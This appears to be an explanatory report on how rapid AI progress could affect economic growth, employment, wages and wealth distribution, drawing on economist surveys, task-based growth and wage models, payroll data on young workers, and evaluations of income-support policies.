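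Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that machines have to take over the vast majority of the weak links before growth accelerates much. The model supports this and also implies that the acceleration could be abrupt. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, if people still do 5% of tasks, unlimited machines in the other 95% raise output 3.6-fold. If people do 1%, output rises about sevenfold, and if they do none, this limit disappears.

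### Is 3.5% too low?

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, and 2.0% if it is slow. If this 1.5-point difference lasted from 2030 to 2050, the economy would end up about a third larger than under slow progress. The weak-link formula, assuming workers don't move to other tasks, gives a gain of about the same size if AI does a quarter of the economy's work in unlimited quantity at an elasticity of 0.5, or half of it at 0.3.

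Since workers earn about two-thirds of GDP, the tasks that AI can do in the rapid scenario could easily make up half the economy. The surveyed 3.5% is then about right at an elasticity of 0.3, but too low at 0.5. If displaced workers find other useful work, it is too low at both elasticities. The calculation leaves out faster research and any improvement in AI after 2030, which would both raise growth further.

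There is also a good argument for modest growth that doesn't depend on bottlenecks. AI in the scenario may cost as much as the people it replaces, and in Jones and Tonetti's model the gain from such a switch comes only afterwards, as machines keep getting cheaper relative to workers. Someone who expects AI to reach human costs in 2030 and then improve slowly should forecast modest growth, even if companies adopt it everywhere.

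Companies probably won't adopt AI everywhere at once. Aghion and Bunel explain that electricity took decades to raise productivity because factories first used it to turn the central shaft that already drove all their machines. The gains came only when small motors let each machine run by itself and owners could rearrange the whole factory. If AI needs a similar reorganisation, much of its effect could come after 2040. That would lower growth in the 2030s but raise it in the years that the 3.5% covers.

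Regulation and physical work are more lasting obstacles. If the law requires a doctor to approve every prescription, approval remains a weak link however well AI prescribes. Building houses and power stations takes time even with good robots, and the robots have to be built first. These obstacles matter most when the elasticity is low, because extra output elsewhere then does little to make up for them.

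The most popular argument for low forecasts comes from past technologies. In an essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American growth stayed at around 2%. This is strong evidence that enormous progress at a few tasks isn't enough to raise growth.

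It is weaker evidence about AI that takes on new tasks, as Jones and Tonetti's own history shows. They estimate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task, American business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity. In the rapid scenario, machines take over new tasks much faster than they did at any time in that period.

A forecast of 3.5% is therefore defensible for someone who expects slow adoption, poor substitutes for human work and little further improvement in AI after 2030. It seems too low for someone who accepts the scenario but doubts even one of these assumptions. If AI does half of the economy's work, an elasticity of 0.5 and an adoption period of twenty years would add about 3.5 points a year to the slow scenario's 2.0%. Growth would then be roughly 5.5%, which is also well within the typical economist's range of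 1% to 7%. Growth of 30% needs much stronger assumptions, above all that no large group of essential tasks is still done by people.

### What growth data can show so far

By October 2026, as Todd noted, AI had not had a large effect on American GDP. Task accounting predicts this. If people do 5.7% of their work with AI's help, and AI saves 27% of the labour cost of that work, productivity is about 0.057 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.9% higher than without AI. Spread over the three years from the release of ChatGPT to the end of 2025, that is 0.3 percentage points a year.

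An effect of this size is very hard to see in the statistics. Suppose productivity growth typically varies by one percentage point from year to year for other reasons. The extra 0.68 points a year that Aghion and Bunel estimate would take about nine years to stand out clearly, and Acemoglu's 0.07 would take more than 800. GDP growth is an even less reliable sign, because building data centres counts towards GDP immediately, whether or not anyone later uses them productively. A quarter or two of fast growth during an investment boom is therefore weak evidence of AI's effect on productivity.

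Researchers can test the explosive models against data much sooner. If growth rises by the same factor each year from 2.5% in 2026 to 30% in 2035, it will reach about 4.3% in 2028 and 7.5% in 2030.

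## Jobs, wages and wealth if progress is fast

Workers may not share in the gains from fast growth. The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expects that, if AI progress is rapid, a smaller share of Americans will work by 2050 and the richest tenth of households will own four-fifths of the country's wealth. Pay could still rise, but in economic models that depends on whether investment keeps up with automation.

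### What the economists expect by 2050

The table shows the economists' median forecasts for 2050. The last column runs from the typical economist's 10th percentile to the 90th.

| Outcome | Recent level | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 62.6% (2025) | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 45.5–61.0% |
| Unemployment | 4% (2025) | 5% | 6% | 6% | 3.2–10.7% |
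| Wealth of the richest tenth | 71.2% (2023) | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 69.9–85.2% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% (2025) | 52% | 50% | 45% | – |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 (2023) | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 | – |

Labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. The richest 10% last owned 80% of American wealth in 1939.

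Karger and colleagues attribute to AI roughly half of the fall in labor force participation if progress is rapid, or about 10 million jobs. From 62% in February 2026, participation falls by 7 points if progress is rapid and by 2.8 if it is slow. They assume AI displaces few people in the slow case, so they attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. In a population of 270 million people aged 16 and over, that is about 11 million, which they round down to 10 million.

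The result depends heavily on the baseline. The Congressional Budget Office expects labour force participation of about 62% in the late 2040s. Against that baseline, rapid progress would remove about 19 million people from the labour force. Calling these "lost jobs" is imprecise, because some people might choose to stop working if AI made them rich enough.

The economists' forecasts also varied widely around their median. Their pooled forecasts for rapid progress gave about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45%. Computer scientists on the LEAP panel gave a median of 50%, and a quarter of them expected 30% or less.

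Unemployment stays low in these forecasts partly because the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. AI experts expect a rate of 8% in 2050 if progress is rapid. Dario Amodei, whom Karger and colleagues cite, warned of 10% to 20% within five years.

The economists expect pay to rise faster if progress is rapid, even though workers would get a smaller share of output. Average hourly pay is output per hour times workers' share of it. With rapid progress, if output per hour grows by 3.6% a year, midway between the economists' forecasts for the late 2020s and the late 2040s, it rises 2.4-fold in 25 years. Workers' share falls by about a fifth, so hourly pay roughly doubles. With slow progress, the same calculation gives a rise of about 54%.

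Yet the median household's income rises by only 24% in the rapid case. This could be because households have fewer earners, or because most of the pay goes to a small group of workers. The economists may also not have checked these answers against each other.

Most of the extra wealth goes to people who are already rich. Assuming total wealth grows in line with the economists' GDP forecasts, the richest tenth would own 2.6 times as much in 2050 as today if progress is rapid, and 1.7 times as much if it is slow. Everyone else would own 1.6 times as much in the rapid case and 1.5 times in the slow one.

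### Why wages could rise or collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which every product requires many tasks of differing complexity. Machines can do all tasks below a certain complexity, and this threshold rises over time. People can do any task, but while labour is scarce they do only those that machines can't.

Automation has two opposing effects on wages. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes each worker's contribution less valuable. Wages rise at first because the output effect is larger, then fall once the crowding effect exceeds it.

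With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, their wage equation simplifies to

wage = [(1 − a) / (a²/K + (1 − a)²)]²

Here a is the share of tasks that machines can do, and K is the amount of capital per worker, such as computers and robots. One unit of capital does as much of a task as one worker, and the wage is 1 when machines do nothing. If K is 10, the wage rises to about 4.7 when machines can do 70% of tasks, then falls to 1.2 at 90%. Between those two points, output rises by about half while wages fall by about three-quarters.

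With more capital, machines produce more, which raises the value of the work that only people can do. Suppose machines go from doing 70% of tasks to doing 90% while capital grows by 5% a year. The wage starts at 4.7, and its final level depends on how long the change takes.

| Time for machines to go from 70% to 90% of tasks | Capital per worker at the end | Wage at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight | 10 | 1.2 |
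| 5 years | 12.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 years | 26.5 | 6.1 |

The technology is the same in every row. Wages rise by 31% in the 20-year case and fall by 60% in the five-year case. Even in the 20-year case, workers' share of output drops from 65% to 25%, so wages can rise while that share falls.

Korinek and Suh also work out what happens in the long run if some tasks always remain for people. Let x be the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and c the rate at which capital grows once machines do nearly everything. The results below assume the same elasticity of 0.5.

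| Speed of automation | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| x is at most half of c | 2x a year |
| x is between half of c and c | 2(c − x) a year |
| x is above c | None, after wages fall to what a machine earns |

In the calibration, capital grows by 18% a year (c), far faster than American capital grows today. If machines took over half of the remaining human tasks in ten years, x would be about 7%, and wages would grow by 14% a year. But if c were only 6%, the same automation would make wages collapse. Forecasters who agree about AI can therefore disagree about whether it makes workers rich or poor if they expect different amounts of investment.

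In their simulations of machines taking over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. With the starting values used, the wage ends up at a little over a third of its initial level. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has built up to make labour scarce again.

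### Could human work stay scarce and well paid?

The same model also provides a good argument for expecting high wages. With unlimited capital and an elasticity of 0.5, the wage is 1/(1 − a)² times its original level, where a is the share of tasks that machines do. That is 100 times when machines do 90% of tasks and 10,000 times when they do 99%. The weak-link argument about growth also applies to pay. If a hospital has unlimited diagnoses but still needs a person for one essential step, that person's time becomes extremely valuable.

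Some jobs might stay with people even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of them, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes technically possible. Care and service work might be a larger source of demand for human labour. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect these occupations to grow from 46% to 57% of the labour force by 2050 if progress is rapid.

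High wages for the last human tasks would help most people only if most people could do those tasks. Korinek and Suh's basic model assumes that everyone can do them. When they let workers differ in skill, the model shows a shrinking group of superstars earning ever more while most workers' pay falls sharply. A former bookkeeper would gain little from a shortage of judges, but might find work caring for elderly people. The optimistic case is more convincing if the remaining jobs are in care work than if they are in a few elite professions.

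Land and minerals are another problem, because investment can't increase their supply. If 10% of income goes to them in the model, capital eventually grows too slowly to keep wages rising, and wages peak after about ten years even with today's slow automation. Automated research would push wages up by making both people and machines more productive. The simulations in which wages collapse leave this out, so they may understate pay during the transition.

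### What payroll data show so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no sign of widespread job losses in American payroll records up to June 2026. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at companies that use the payroll firm ADP. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

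Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the rest. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Overall employment can be healthy despite a gap this large among young workers. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations, so a 19% shortfall in that group is at most about 1% of all the jobs in the sample.

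Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than firing those they had, and base pay changed little. This is what we would expect early on if AI replaces beginners' work, since not hiring someone is easier than firing them. Unemployment and average wages could therefore look normal while it becomes harder to start a career.

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other studies that found a similar pattern, with weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain from 2022.

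The share of US output that goes to workers is a poor early sign of AI's effect. It has been falling since about 2000, long before ChatGPT, and would fall further if profits rose for any reason.

### How to tell early displacement from other causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, might have led companies to cut hiring. But adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths almost unchanged, at 18 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after interest rates began to fall. Adjusting for remote work reduces the estimate only to about 15 points.

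Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate to 9 points. The pandemic may have damaged students' education and made graduates less attractive to employers. But AI is also good at the kind of written knowledge universities teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect. Exposed occupations with few graduates declined too, which schooling alone doesn't explain well.

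The exposed occupations also had a hiring boom early in the pandemic. Employment of young people in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs, then fell by about 30. The end of the boom could explain the first 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17.

Another reason for caution is that a large government survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical companies, and smaller companies may have hired some of the young people missing from the ADP data.

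The best evidence that AI contributed to the decline in young workers' employment is that it fell most where people mainly have AI do tasks for them, rather than where they mainly use it to help with their own work. This pattern is hard to explain with interest rates or remote work. However, a Danish study that Karger and colleagues cite found similar declines among young workers, and these were not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI.

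Following the same people as they age would help identify the cause. If it is poor schooling during the pandemic, those students should still have the problem in their thirties, and later graduates should do better. If it is AI, each new group of graduates should struggle, and the gap should reach older workers as AI learns to do work that requires more experience. A large employer could provide stronger evidence by giving AI tools to randomly chosen offices first and comparing how many beginners they hire with how many the other offices hire.

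### Do the popular policies suit a fast scenario?

Karger and colleagues asked about six policies, four of which would directly support workers. The table shows how many people want each and how the median economist thinks it would change participation in 2030.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Effect on participation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.5, or +1 if progress is rapid |
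| Unemployment benefit of 75% of salary for 18 months | 62.3% | 64.0% | 0 |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 47.9% | −2 |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% | +1 to +2 |

Different expectations about AI hardly explain why the public is so much keener on a job guarantee than the economists are, because the public thinks rapid progress is only slightly more likely than the economists do. The question about support didn't specify a scenario, so the economists were mostly judging these policies for a world without rapid progress.

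If progress is rapid, retraining is forecast to have a worthwhile but limited effect, raising labor force participation by about one percentage point. That is about 2.8 million people, and nearly half of the 2.2-point difference between slow and rapid progress in 2030, but the difference grows to 4.2 points by 2050. Several economists doubted that retraining could keep pace with automation.

Retraining helps if human skills are still scarce somewhere. A bookkeeper who becomes a nurse gains a lot if hospitals need nurses. But if labour is no longer scarce, as in the model's wage collapse, changing occupation doesn't raise a worker's pay. If progress is fast, AI might also become able to do the new job before the worker finishes a two-year course.

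Payroll taxes would pay for retraining and the higher unemployment benefit. If workers' share of output fell from 55.5% to 45%, the payroll tax base would shrink by about a fifth relative to the economy, just as more people needed help. The benefit would end after 18 months, but in the simulation where wages collapse temporarily, they take years to recover.

A basic income would suit a wage collapse better because people would receive it whether or not they could find work. The economists' main objections are that it would discourage work and require a 15% sales tax. Discouraging work matters less if machines can do most of it. The cost remains a serious problem, since paying about 270 million people $1,000 a month would take $3.2 trillion a year, more than a tenth of American GDP. A much larger economy could afford it more easily, but the economy wouldn't become that large quickly at the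 3.5% growth the economists forecast.

The job guarantee has a similar funding problem. The survey's version would be funded by a 0.5% sales tax, which would raise about $100 billion a year if it applied to all consumer spending. At $30,000 a year for a full-time job, that would pay about 3 million people, before the cost of benefits and administration. AI might displace 10 million.

The economists' preferences are therefore reasonable if progress is slow or moderate but probably inadequate if it is rapid. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that policy should adapt as the path of AI becomes clearer. Governments could prepare by passing a law that automatically extends income support when the share of adults in work falls below a set level. Such a law would cost little if progress were slow, and legislators could pass it without first agreeing on how fast AI will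 improve.
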